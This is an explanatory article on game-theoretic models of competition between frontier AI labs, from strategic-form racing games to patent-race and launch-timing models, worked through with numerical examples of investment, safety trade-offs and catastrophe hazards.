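# Game models of competition between frontier AI labs: strategic-form games, innovation races and their calibration

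## What the models describe: labs, choices, payoffs and risk

Game models of AI competition are small mathematical descriptions of what rival developers do when each one's best decision depends on what the others decide. Economists built the forerunners around 1980 to describe firms racing for a patent. Since the 2010s, economists and AI researchers have adapted them to companies that build advanced AI. The models describe how much these companies invest, how much safety they give up for speed, and when they release their systems.

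Frontier labs are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Their main input is compute, meaning chips, data centers and the electricity to run them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research, which trains stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. For the baseline lab, Gan assumes that 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

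The models focus on three decisions a lab makes: how much to invest in capability research, how much to spend on safety, and when to release. Each model usually lets labs choose one or two of these and fixes the rest. Gan holds safety spending constant and lets each lab choose its research share, which then determines when the lab reaches its goal.

### One game in numbers

A game in strategic form consists of its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. Each player chooses without seeing what the others chose. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. It can include harm as well as profit, but only harm that the player counts. In Gan's model, for example, the labs' payoffs exclude losses to people outside the labs.

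*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model simple enough to solve by hand. The players are two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two labs. Each player either develops at a baseline rate (pacing) or speeds up at the expense of safety work (racing). The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both players choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If one paces while the other races, the pacing player comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either player races, both lose c, which represents the added danger.

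Let A = 12, B = 4, x = 1/4 and c = 1, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. If both labs pace, each expects the average of 12 and 4, which is 8. If only one lab races, it expects (3/4 × 12) + (1/4 × 4) − 1 = 9, and its rival expects 5. If both race, the odds are even again and each expects 8 − 1 = 7.

| | Lab 2 paces | Lab 2 races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab 1 paces | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Lab 1 races | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

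The first number in each cell is Lab 1's payoff. If Lab 2 paces, Lab 1 gets 8 by pacing and 9 by racing. If Lab 2 races, Lab 1 gets 5 by pacing and 7 by racing. Racing gives Lab 1 a higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates pacing. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for Lab 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Here the only equilibrium is for both labs to race. If both paced, either lab would gain 1 by switching to racing. The labs therefore get 7 each, though they would get 8 each if both paced. Neither has made a mistake, but an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

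### Three orders of payoff

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses four letters for the payoffs. Each player gets R if both hold back and P if neither does. If only one player defects (here, races), that player gets T and the other gets S. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The table above meets this condition, with 9 > 8 > 7 > 5.

If the danger cost c rises from 1 to 3 and everything else stays the same, mutual pacing still yields 8, but racing alone yields only 7, so a lab that expects its rival to pace prefers to pace too. This is a stag hunt: R is the largest payoff, S the smallest, and T and P lie between them. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs pace and one where both race. Pacing can now be rational,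 but it depends on each lab trusting the other to pace. The game changes at c = (½ − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers. This threshold is a lab's expected gain, before the danger cost, from racing against a rival that paces.

Producing a game of Chicken requires a different change. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, so each player does worst when neither yields. The model by Abraham and colleagues cannot produce this order because the cost c is the same whether one player races or both do, but they list a cost that grows with the number of racers as a possible extension. If the cost is 1 when one lab races and 4 when both do, each lab gets 4 from mutual racing, less than the 5 it would get by yielding. There are then two equilibria in which one lab races and the other paces, and each lab prefers the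 one where it races.

| Game | Danger cost | Both pace (R) | Race alone (T) | Pace alone (S) | Both race (P) | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 | both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 | both pace, or both race |
| Chicken | 1 if one races, 4 if both do | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | one races, one paces |

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, compared these three games to study when states cooperate, and observed that in a game played once only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The order is enough to find the stable outcomes in the table, but in the stag hunt a lab must also guess which of two stable outcomes its rival expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test that uses the sizes: if T + P exceeds R + S, defection is "risk-dominant", meaning that it has the higher expected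 payoff for a player who thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the stag hunt above, T + P is 12 and R + S is 11, so an unsure lab races, for an expected payoff of 6 rather than 5.5. With these numbers, pacing has the higher expected payoff only when c exceeds 4, so when c is between 2 and 4, restraint is stable once established but hard to reach.

Oye cautions anyone studying rivals in conflict to check first that both would prefer mutual restraint. If one of them would not, the game is what he calls Deadlock, and restraint offers no shared gain. There is dispute over which of these preference orders describes AI labs.

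### Leads, learning and reactions

In a one-shot game, each lab chooses once, without knowing what the others chose. No lab can be ahead, because nothing has happened yet. A lab also can't learn partway through that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, or slow down because a rival did.

The gap appeared in the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this was not evidence about a single play, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game. If players know which round is last, they should defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Without a known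 last round, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. That threat can sustain cooperation if both care enough about later rounds.

Abraham and colleagues point out that an AI race fits neither pattern well, since the arrival of the decisive technology ends the game. In their dynamic version, the technology may arrive in any round, and the players collect interim returns until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when arrival in any one round is unlikely and when joint pacing yields higher interim returns than joint racing.

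In a game that unfolds over time, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could come up, including ones that never do. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on a threat that a lab would not want to carry out. For example, a lab might announce that it will release an untested model the day a rival launches, although doing so would hurt it more than waiting. If the rival believes this and holds back, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium and the threat is never tested. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define it as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after any history, so each threat must be worth carrying out if the situation arises.

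A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state, such as who leads and by how much. Maskin and Tirole argue that this restriction is practical because it usually leaves far fewer equilibria and makes models easier to estimate and simulate. However, it also excludes grudges and reputations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, past choices don't affect future payoffs, so the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to race in every round, even when threats could sustain restraint in other subgame-perfect equilibria. Whether a model predicts restraint can therefore depend on which kind of equilibrium its builder looks for.

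A model can also span months and still be a one-shot game. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share at the start and keeps it, whatever its rivals do. He lists this as a limitation, because seeing who is ahead and changing strategy could alter the speed of the race.

### Hazard, time and the prize

In these models, danger is expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a total H, and the probability that the event happens in that time is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the earlier months passed safely.

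The correction matters mainly when risk is high. A 75 percent chance of disaster corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. Hazards also add across labs. If three labs each create a hazard of 1 percent a month and a disaster at any of them ruins all three, each lab faces a hazard of 3 percent a month, or about a 30 percent chance of disaster over a year, and controls only a third of that hazard. Patent-race models use the same mathematics, but there the hazard is the chance per month of making the discovery.

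Discounting reduces the value of later payoffs. Gan uses a rate of 0.25 percent a month, so 100 dollars a year from now count as about 97 today. A hazard that continues regardless of what the lab does has the same effect. Adding the 1 percent monthly hazard lowers the value to about 86 dollars. Such a hazard gives the lab a reason to hurry. A lab has a reason to slow down only if slower work reduces the danger, for example by giving safety research time to catch up. In Gan's calibration, if safety research added no knowledge, delay would only add months of exposure, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

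The prize is what the winner gains over what a lab gets without winning. In the two-by-two game it is A − B, or 8. To connect the prize to effort, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to a production function with two differences: what comes out is a probability, and a rival's effort counts against one's own. The simplest version, from Gordon Tullock's work of 1980, belongs to what *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes as arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all contests. A contestant's chance equals its share of total effort:

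chance of winning = own effort ÷ everyone's effort

If each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, labs that spend 6, 3 and 1 billion dollars win with probability 60, 30 and 10 percent. A sensitivity parameter sets how much a spending advantage improves a lab's chances. In the version that Jia and colleagues describe, this parameter is an exponent applied to each lab's effort before the shares are calculated. An exponent of 2 raises the biggest spender's chance from 60 to 78 percent. As the exponent falls toward zero, the labs' chances become equal, and as it grows without limit, the top spender's chance approaches 100 percent.

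Even the simple formula produces overspending. If two labs compete for a prize worth $8 billion, each spends $2 billion in the Nash equilibrium and has an even chance of winning, for an expected net gain of $2 billion. If one lab spent $3 billion while the other stayed at $2 billion, it would win 60 percent of the time but net only $1.8 billion on average. If it spent $1 billion instead, it would net about $1.7 billion. If both spent $1 billion, their odds would still be even and each would net $3 billion, but either could then do better by spending more.

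The share formula depends on the ratio of the labs' spending, so 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 against 1. Another common version, the logit, uses the difference instead. Gan uses a logit with arrival dates in place of spending, so the odds depend on how many months one lab is ahead of another. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much each month of lead changes the odds, and Gan fits it to an assumed racing speed.

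### What the numbers are for

At a minimum, a model can show that a mechanism is possible. The first table proves that two labs can both race even though both would prefer that neither did, and even if neither is reckless or misinformed. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

A second use is to rank policies, which is the purpose Abraham and colleagues built their model for. This mostly requires inequalities, so a policymaker needs to know whether c is above or below the threshold but not its exact value. If c is below the threshold, self-interest will override a promise to pace, and a policy has to change the payoffs. If c is above it, ways of verifying that the other side is pacing can be enough.

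Only the third use, giving magnitudes, needs calibration, which means setting parameters so that the model reproduces chosen target values. Gan, for example, reports that three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, and calculating those figures requires a value for every parameter. Gan takes four of his targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three frontier companies going at full speed get through the stretch in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A government cap on each company's risk lowers that chance to about 40 percent. A constant hazard would have to be 7.7 percent a month to produce the 75 percent chance, or 1.6 percent a month to produce the 25 percent chance in another case Gan runs.

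Estimating a parameter requires data. An engineer with long records of pump failures, for example, can estimate a failure rate and its margin of error. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and Gan states that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. A calibrated model's agreement with its targets is no evidence that the model is right, because the modeler chose the parameters to make it agree.

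## The first innovation races: how much to invest, 1979 to 1982

The first patent-race models showed how much firms would spend on research if only the first to succeed won anything. One question they raised, whether another competitor makes everyone race harder, now applies to AI labs.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, supposed that n identical firms are after the same invention. Each firm spends money to buy a hazard rate of discovery, h. More spending raises h, though beyond some point each extra dollar raises it by less. The first firm to discover takes a prize, V, whose size everyone knows in advance, and the others get nothing. There is only one race. (Hunt (2001), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, later strung such races together, so that a winner's profits last only until the next patentable discovery.)

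Each firm's discovery date is random. A hazard of 0.7 a year means an average wait of 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months. The firms' discovery dates are independent, so the rivals' hazards add up to a total, a. A firm with hazard h comes first with probability h/(a + h), which is the share formula for contests with hazards in place of spending. Unlike in a plain contest, extra effort by every firm also brings the discovery sooner.

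### What a place in the race is worth

The payoff takes three steps. The race is still open at time t with probability e^(−(a+h)t). If it is open, the firm discovers at rate h. A prize that arrives at time t is worth V·e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Multiplying these together and adding up over all future dates gives

expected prize = V·h ÷ (r + a + h)

Loury's firm pays its whole research budget, x, at the start:

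payoff with up-front spending = V·h ÷ (r + a + h) − x

(In Loury's paper V is an income that flows forever, so the prize is V/r. Here V is a lump sum.)

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, kept nearly all of this and changed when the firm pays. Their firm spends x per year until somebody makes the discovery, and then stops. Since it pays x at every moment the race is open, its expected bill in today's money is x/(r + a + h), and so

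payoff with running costs = (V·h − x) ÷ (r + a + h)

They also allow for a fixed entry fee, which can wait. The change looks like bookkeeping, but it reverses one of Loury's main results.

### An example with running costs

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and a hazard of h costs 50h² million dollars a year. Doubling the hazard then quadruples the annual cost.

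To find the best h, write U for the value of a firm's place in the race. Discovery brings the firm V, but it also ends the race, so the firm gives up U. The net gain from winning is V − U. The firm should raise h until the cost of a little more hazard, which is 100h, equals that gain:

100h = 100 − U

When all n firms choose the same h, U is (100h − 50h²)/(0.1 + nh). Substituting this into the condition gives a quadratic equation:

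(100n − 50)h² − (100n − 110)h − 10 = 0

For two firms this is 150h² − 90h − 10 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.696. Each firm then spends $24.2 million a year. Its payoff is (69.6 − 24.2)/1.49 = 30.4, which equals 100 − 69.6 and so confirms the solution.

| | Hazard per firm | Expected months to discovery | Payoff per firm ($m) | Combined payoff ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | 0.36 | 33 | 64 | 64 |
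| Two rivals | 0.70 | 8.6 | 30 | 61 |
| Three rivals | 0.81 | 4.9 | 19 | 57 |
| Two firms maximizing joint profit | 0.27 | 22 | 36 | 73 |

The expected time to discovery is one divided by the total hazard. With two rivals the total hazard is 1.39 a year, so discovery takes about nine months on average, compared with nearly three years for a firm alone. Most of the increase in the hazard comes from each firm working harder. Two firms that each kept to the lone firm's pace would need about 17 months.

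They don't keep to it because a firm does best at 0.60 when its rival is at 0.36. The rival then does best at 0.68, and the best replies keep rising in smaller steps until they settle at 0.70.

### Does another rival make each firm work harder?

With running costs, another rival makes each firm invest more. The rival lowers U, the value of a place in the race, because the firm is more likely to lose. The firm gives up U when it wins, so a lower U means it gains more by ending the race now. In the example, h = 1 − U/100, so h rises as U falls.

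When firms pay for research up front, an extra rival mostly does not lead each firm to invest more. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) attributes the difference from models with running costs to how the rival affects expected costs. An extra rival lowers the expected reward in both models. It also lowers expected running costs, because the race ends sooner and all firms stop paying. Up-front spending is the same however soon the race ends.

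The example can show this too if a hazard of h costs 50h² million dollars, paid once at the start. Because one half of this table uses a one-off payment and the other an annual one, only the direction of change can be compared between them.

| Number of firms | Running costs: hazard per firm | Running costs: months to discovery | Up-front: hazard per firm | Up-front: months to discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
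| 1 | 0.36 | 33 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 4.9 | 0.46 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 7.1 |

Loury's result, often stated as "more firms, less effort each", holds only from two firms upward. Here, adding a second firm raises effort per firm from 0.40 to 0.50. In his model, a small increase in rivalry, a, raises a firm's best h if h is larger than r + a, and lowers it if h is smaller. A lone firm has a = 0, so unless it is working very slowly, its h probably exceeds r and the first rival raises its effort. With two or more equal firms, a is at least as large as h, so h is smaller than r + a and each further rival lowers effort.

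In both models, discovery comes sooner when there are more firms. In the model with up-front spending, this holds only if, when one firm raises its effort, the others don't cut theirs by more than it added. Loury treats this condition as reasonable.

So in these models, whether more labs means harder racing depends on whether a losing lab can stop paying. Reinganum thought running costs more realistic, since real firms can and would stop spending once a rival had the patent. Castañeda Sabido (1994), in *R & D Investment in Strategic Settings*, a survey of patent races, recommends the up-front version where research mainly means building laboratories and buying equipment. He also cites a 1967 study by Frederic Scherer that found more research in concentrated industries, which fits up-front spending better. This is weak evidence, because concentrated industries differ from fragmented ones in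 many other ways. A frontier AI lab seems to have both kinds of cost, since it pays for chips and data centers early, and for electricity and salaries as it goes. If a rival wins, the lab can still use its chips to serve customers, so the money spent on them is not entirely wasted.

### Too much effort, or too little

The last row of the first table shows what two firms would do if they maximized their combined profit. Each would choose 0.27 instead of the 0.70 it chooses when racing. Racing raises the expected value of the prize by $9 million, from $84 million to $93 million, because the prize arrives earlier, but it raises the firms' expected spending by about $21 million, from $11 million to $32 million.

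The reason is that each firm counts the whole prize as its gain, although much of that gain comes from reducing its rival's chance of winning. If both firms start at 0.27, either can raise its own payoff from 36 to 43 by moving to 0.57, but this lowers its rival's payoff from 36 to 25. The incentive is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that each firm chooses how much effort to make instead of choosing between two actions.

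Both early models find that a given number of firms over-invests. Lee and Wilde list this among Loury's conclusions, and it still holds after their change to the costs. Castañeda Sabido's survey disagrees in part, describing effort under up-front spending as too low. That can't be right for a fixed number of firms when the prize equals the social value of the discovery. In the up-front example, two rivals choose 0.50 each, but joint profit is highest at 0.26. The remark makes more sense if he had free entry in mind, where Loury found that there can be too many firms, each working below its most efficient scale.

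Entry is wasteful for the same reason as effort, because each entrant considers its own profit and ignores what it takes from the firms already there. Suppose that joining the race in the running-cost example costs $15 million. A third firm expects to make $19 million before the fee, so it joins. A fourth would expect just under $14 million, so it stays out. After fees, the three firms together net about $12 million, while a single firm would net $49 million. If entry is free and research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, there is no limit to the number of firms that enter.

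These results assume that the loser gets nothing. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) gave the loser a smaller prize, for example because it can copy the winner's invention. The firms still over-invest if that prize is worth less than still being in the race. If it is worth more, each firm would rather its rival won, and both under-invest. In the running-cost example, the switch comes when the loser gets about $64 million, which is also the payoff of a firm with no rival. At that point a firm loses nothing by being beaten, so it chooses 0.36, as it would if it were alone. If copying is instant and complete, so that both firms get $100 million whoever wins, each chooses only 0.23, while 0.40 would maximize their joint profit. Doraszelski's own figures show the same reversal, with investment going from about twice the joint optimum to a little over half of it.

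He also proves that a planner can always correct the firms' effort by choosing the rewards. In the example, cutting the winner's prize from $100 million to about $37 million, with nothing for the loser, lowers the effort of two rivals to 0.27 each. Other pairs of prizes produce the same effort and leave the firms richer.

The other distortion arises even without rivals, because the winner collects V but the discovery may be worth more or less than V to everyone else. Customers usually keep part of the benefit, and other researchers learn from the result. Doraszelski cites 1977 case studies by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the innovating firm. As an example of the opposite case, he cites firms that patent everything around a core invention mainly to keep competitors out.

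These two distortions can cancel. If the discovery in the example is worth $200 million to society, the best pace for two firms is 0.40 each, so a race at 0.70 is still too fast. A pace of 0.70 would be best only if the discovery were worth about $554 million to society, more than five times the prize. If the discovery harms outsiders and its net value to society is only $50 million, the best pace is 0.18, and the firms race at almost four times that. The model can't settle which case applies because it takes the social value as an input, and for advanced AI people disagree even about whether that value is positive or negative.

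### Known dates and changing effort

These results depend heavily on chance. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that a monopolist can sometimes profit by moving first to keep competitors out. They also studied races in which a firm's spending determines its discovery date with certainty. Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing Of Innovation*, compares such a race to an auction, in which the highest bidder gets the earliest date and takes the whole prize.

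Two identical firms then have no stable level of spending. If both spend the same amount and share the prize, either can spend slightly more and take all of it. If they outbid each other until each spends the full value of the prize, each gets only half of it back and would have done better to stay out. In the simplest version, with a prize of 100 and no discounting, the only equilibrium is for each firm to pick its spending at random between 0 and 100. Each then spends 50 on average, wins half the time and makes no profit on average. When dates are uncertain, spending slightly more raises a firm's chance of winning only slightly, which is why the two rivals in the running-cost example still keep a combined payoff of 61. When dates are certain, a firm with a small advantage can end up as the only one doing research.

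Reinganum's 1982 model kept the luck and let firms change their effort as time passes. At each moment a firm chooses how fast to acquire knowledge, u, which costs u²/2 and gives a hazard of λu. Everyone gives up at a fixed date T. If the winner takes everything and T is very far away, her solution reduces to

u at time t = λ·V·e^(rt) × 2(n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1)

The fraction at the end is two-thirds for two firms and four-fifths for three, so each firm again puts in more effort when it has more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde's model. The corresponding choices in the example, 0.70 and 0.81, are close to these fractions because the example's discount rate is low. As the deadline nears, effort rises to λ·V·e^(rT) regardless of the number of firms.

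Effort in this solution grows over time, but mostly as an artifact of how Reinganum treats discounting. She discounts costs but holds the present value of the prize constant, so research gets cheaper relative to the prize every year. The deadline also affects effort. Doraszelski shows that if both costs and the prize are discounted and there is no deadline, firms hold their effort constant, as they do in Lee and Wilde's model.

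Her treatment of imitation has held up better. A larger reward for imitators lowers every firm's effort before the deadline, though not to zero, because a firm that waits can't be sure that anyone will succeed. In one of her examples, the winner and the imitators earn the same, and with n firms each gets 4/(n + 1)² of what a sole owner would earn, or 44 percent with two firms and 25 percent with three. Adding firms then lowers each one's effort instead of raising it, even with running costs, because they will have to share the market afterwards.

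### Nobody is ever ahead

Reinganum allowed firms to respond to how much knowledge they and their rivals had built up, but in equilibrium they ignore it. This is because all these models use an exponential distribution of discovery times, which is memoryless, so a firm's chance of success in the next month depends only on its effort in that month. A firm that has worked at 0.70 for two years and a newcomer that starts at 0.70 today are equally likely to discover first.

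This simplifies the mathematics. The race looks the same on every day it remains open, so Lee and Wilde lose nothing by having firms choose their effort once. But Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that the word "race" doesn't really apply, since no firm can pull ahead, and that no firm can scare off a rival by starting early. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, later traced the problem to a missing term. He writes a firm's hazard as the sum of one part that depends on current effort and another that grows with its stock of knowledge. In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, the knowledge part is zero, so past research is worth nothing to the firm that did it.

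## Leaders, laggards and the date of launch, 1983 to 2011

If past research raises a firm's chance of discovery, one firm can be ahead, and a firm that is behind has to decide whether to continue. In the first model in Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), a firm's hazard of discovery depends only on the total time it has spent on research. Research costs the same every month, and a firm that stops can't come back. The project would be profitable for one firm alone, but if two firms continued to the end, both would lose money. Under these conditions, a firm that starts even slightly later than its rival gives up at once.

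Suppose the prize is $100 million, research costs each firm $40 million a year and there is no discounting. The first year is groundwork and cannot produce the discovery. After that each firm's hazard rate is 1 a year, so a firm working alone takes another year on average. It expects to spend $80 million and net $20 million. If two firms start together and both stay, the second phase lasts only six months on average. Each firm then expects to spend $60 million for an even chance of the prize, and so loses $10 million on average.

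Now let firm B start a month after firm A. If both stayed to the end, B would still win 46 percent of the time. It quits anyway:

1. A's remaining costs shrink as it works through the groundwork. After about 2.3 months, A would break even from there on even if B never left, so A stays whatever B does.
2. At that date B has only 1.3 months of experience and would expect to lose $8 million by continuing. It therefore quits then at the latest.
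3. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to quit earlier. A few weeks of research will leave it alone in the race.
4. B can foresee it too. Anything it spends before that date is wasted, so it quits on the first day.

Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. B could win by luck, but it can never overtake A in experience, so A always reaches the safe point first. If B could commit to continuing whatever happened, A would quit instead. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes that threat, because B would lose money by carrying it out.

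The outcome also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were $130 million, both firms would stay to the end, and A's extra month would only improve its odds of winning.

### How a follower can jump ahead

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. In their second model, Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into a preliminary invention and a patentable design. In the example, suppose the groundwork now ends at a random time, with a hazard of 1 a year, so that it still takes a year on average. Once one firm finishes this stage, the other would expect to lose $5 million by continuing, so it quits and leaves the winner with a project worth $60 million.

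The two firms are therefore competing for $60 million in the first stage. Each has an even chance of winning and expects to spend $20 million, for an expected net gain of $10 million. Both now take part, though the average research time is the same as before. B's late start hurts B only if A finishes the stage during the month it works alone.

Slow observation also lets a follower catch up. In the third model, progress involves no luck, and the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than double the cost of one, and it sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. The table gives the equilibrium when the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15.

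| Steps left | Leader | Follower | Expected payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 (tied) | two steps | two steps | 20 each |
| 3 and 4 | one step (43%) or two (57%) | quits (89%) or two steps (11%) | 79 and 0 |
| 2 and 4 | one step at a time | quits | 90 and 0 |

Tied firms move as fast as they can, because a lead of one step raises a firm's payoff from 20 to 79. When the gap is one step, both firms have to randomize. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would save money by taking single steps, and the follower could then catch up. If the leader were sure to take two steps, the follower would quit. The contest ends once the gap reaches two steps.

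A larger prize makes the leader work harder. If the prize doubles, the leader takes two steps 82 percent of the time instead of 57 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues say the follower's expected effort also rises, but by their formula it falls in this example, because the follower quits 95 percent of the time instead of 89 percent.

The period length is the information lag. Halving this lag means a follower stays in the race only when it is within half a step of the leader. As the lag approaches zero, any lead is decisive again.

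### Who works harder

Quitting is the most extreme response to being behind. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner of a race to a finishing line often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When the rival does affect the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage.

Two years later, Harris and Vickers (1987) added chance in *Racing with Uncertainty*, and the contest lasted longer. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows. This holds throughout their main model, where a single number describes the state of the race, but only under certain conditions in a second model with two dimensions. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms step up their research if the follower catches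 up.

The running-cost example from the previous section shows the pattern if each firm now has to succeed twice and nothing else changes.

| Successes still needed | Hazard of firm 1 | Hazard of firm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader's next success wins the prize, which improves its position by $47 million. The follower's next success only brings it level, which is worth $25 million, so the follower works about half as hard and tends to fall further behind. If it draws level, each firm has $70 million to gain from the last success, and effort rises sharply. Effort also depends on how close the firms are to the finish, since total effort is no higher when they are tied at the start than when one is ahead.

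Doraszelski found that the follower may work harder than the leader. Because past knowledge adds to the hazard in his model, a firm with a large stock of it has less to gain from extra effort now, and it eases off. The follower eventually invests more than the leader, but it may invest less early in the race, when each addition to knowledge may be worth more than the one before. Total spending isn't necessarily highest when the firms are level.

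The two results differ because a lead in the staged races raises the value of the leader's next success, while a lead in Doraszelski's model is a stock of knowledge that partly replaces current effort. He had to solve the model numerically because its equations have no general analytical solution.

He also points to cases where the challenged firm sped up. After Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome in 1998, the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still completed a draft first, in 2000. When Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it the next year. These cases are anecdotes, but they fit poorly with models in which the race ends once one firm falls behind.

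### Choosing a launch date

All these races end with the discovery. In timing games, the new technology already exists and each firm only decides when to launch it. Reinganum published the basic model in 1981, and Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole changed its central assumption in 1985. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out both versions. In both, two firms can launch, and the cost of launching falls over time. The first to launch earns extra profit, partly at the other's expense.

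Once one firm has launched, the other simply picks its own best date. Both payoffs therefore depend only on the date of the first launch, t. Economists write L(t) for the leader's payoff and F(t) for the follower's, both in today's money:

L(t) = old profit until t + profit as sole launcher until the follower's date + shared profit afterwards − cost of launching at t

F(t) = old profit until t + reduced profit until the follower's date + shared profit afterwards − cost of launching at the follower's date

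Suppose each firm earns $10 million a year before any launch. After the first launch, the leader earns $30 million a year and the other firm $5 million. Once both have launched, each earns $15 million. Launching costs $150 million today, and that cost falls continuously at 30 percent a year. The discount rate is 10 percent.

A firm that waits saves 40 percent of the launch cost per year, counting both the falling cost and the interest. The follower gains $10 million a year by launching, so it waits until the cost falls to $25 million, after 6.0 years. A leader that didn't have to worry about its rival would gain $20 million a year by launching, so it would launch when the cost reached $50 million, after 3.7 years.

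| Date of first launch (years) | Payoff to leader, L ($m) | Payoff to follower, F ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 114 | 100 |
| 3.7 | 121 | 107 |
| 5 | 118 | 111 |
| 6.0 | 114 | 114 |

Both firms would like to lead at 3.7 years. But if one plans to launch then, the other gets nearly 121 instead of 107 by launching just before it. The first firm would then rather launch slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every date where L is above F, so the planned launch moves earlier until it reaches 0.9 years, where the curves cross. Before that date, each firm would rather be second. In equilibrium, one firm launches at 0.9 years and the other follows at 6.0 years, with each firm equally likely to go first.

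The threat of preemption makes the two firms' payoffs equal, at $96 million each. The leader gets nearly three more years as sole launcher, but it pays $115 million to launch instead of $50 million, and pays it sooner. If the technology had never existed, each firm would have had $100 million, the value of earning $10 million a year forever. The payoffs would be equal with other numbers too, but whether the firms end up worse off than without the technology depends on the numbers chosen, particularly on how much a launch hurts the other firm.

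In Reinganum's version, the firms commit to their launch dates at the start. One launches at 3.7 years and the other at 6.0, and the leader keeps its advantage, with a payoff of 121 against 107. Fudenberg and Tirole assumed instead that firms cannot commit and that each sees a rival's launch immediately and can respond. Under these assumptions, the gain from being first disappears.

They also found that firms can avoid the rush if that gain is small enough. If the sole launcher earns $25 million instead of $30 million, a firm that leads at its best date gets 115.8. If both wait 8.3 years and launch together, each gets 116.4, so neither gains by launching first. Launching early, at 2.0 years, is still an equilibrium, with about 100 for each firm. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, report Fudenberg and Tirole's view that firms would naturally settle on the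 equilibrium that is better for both.

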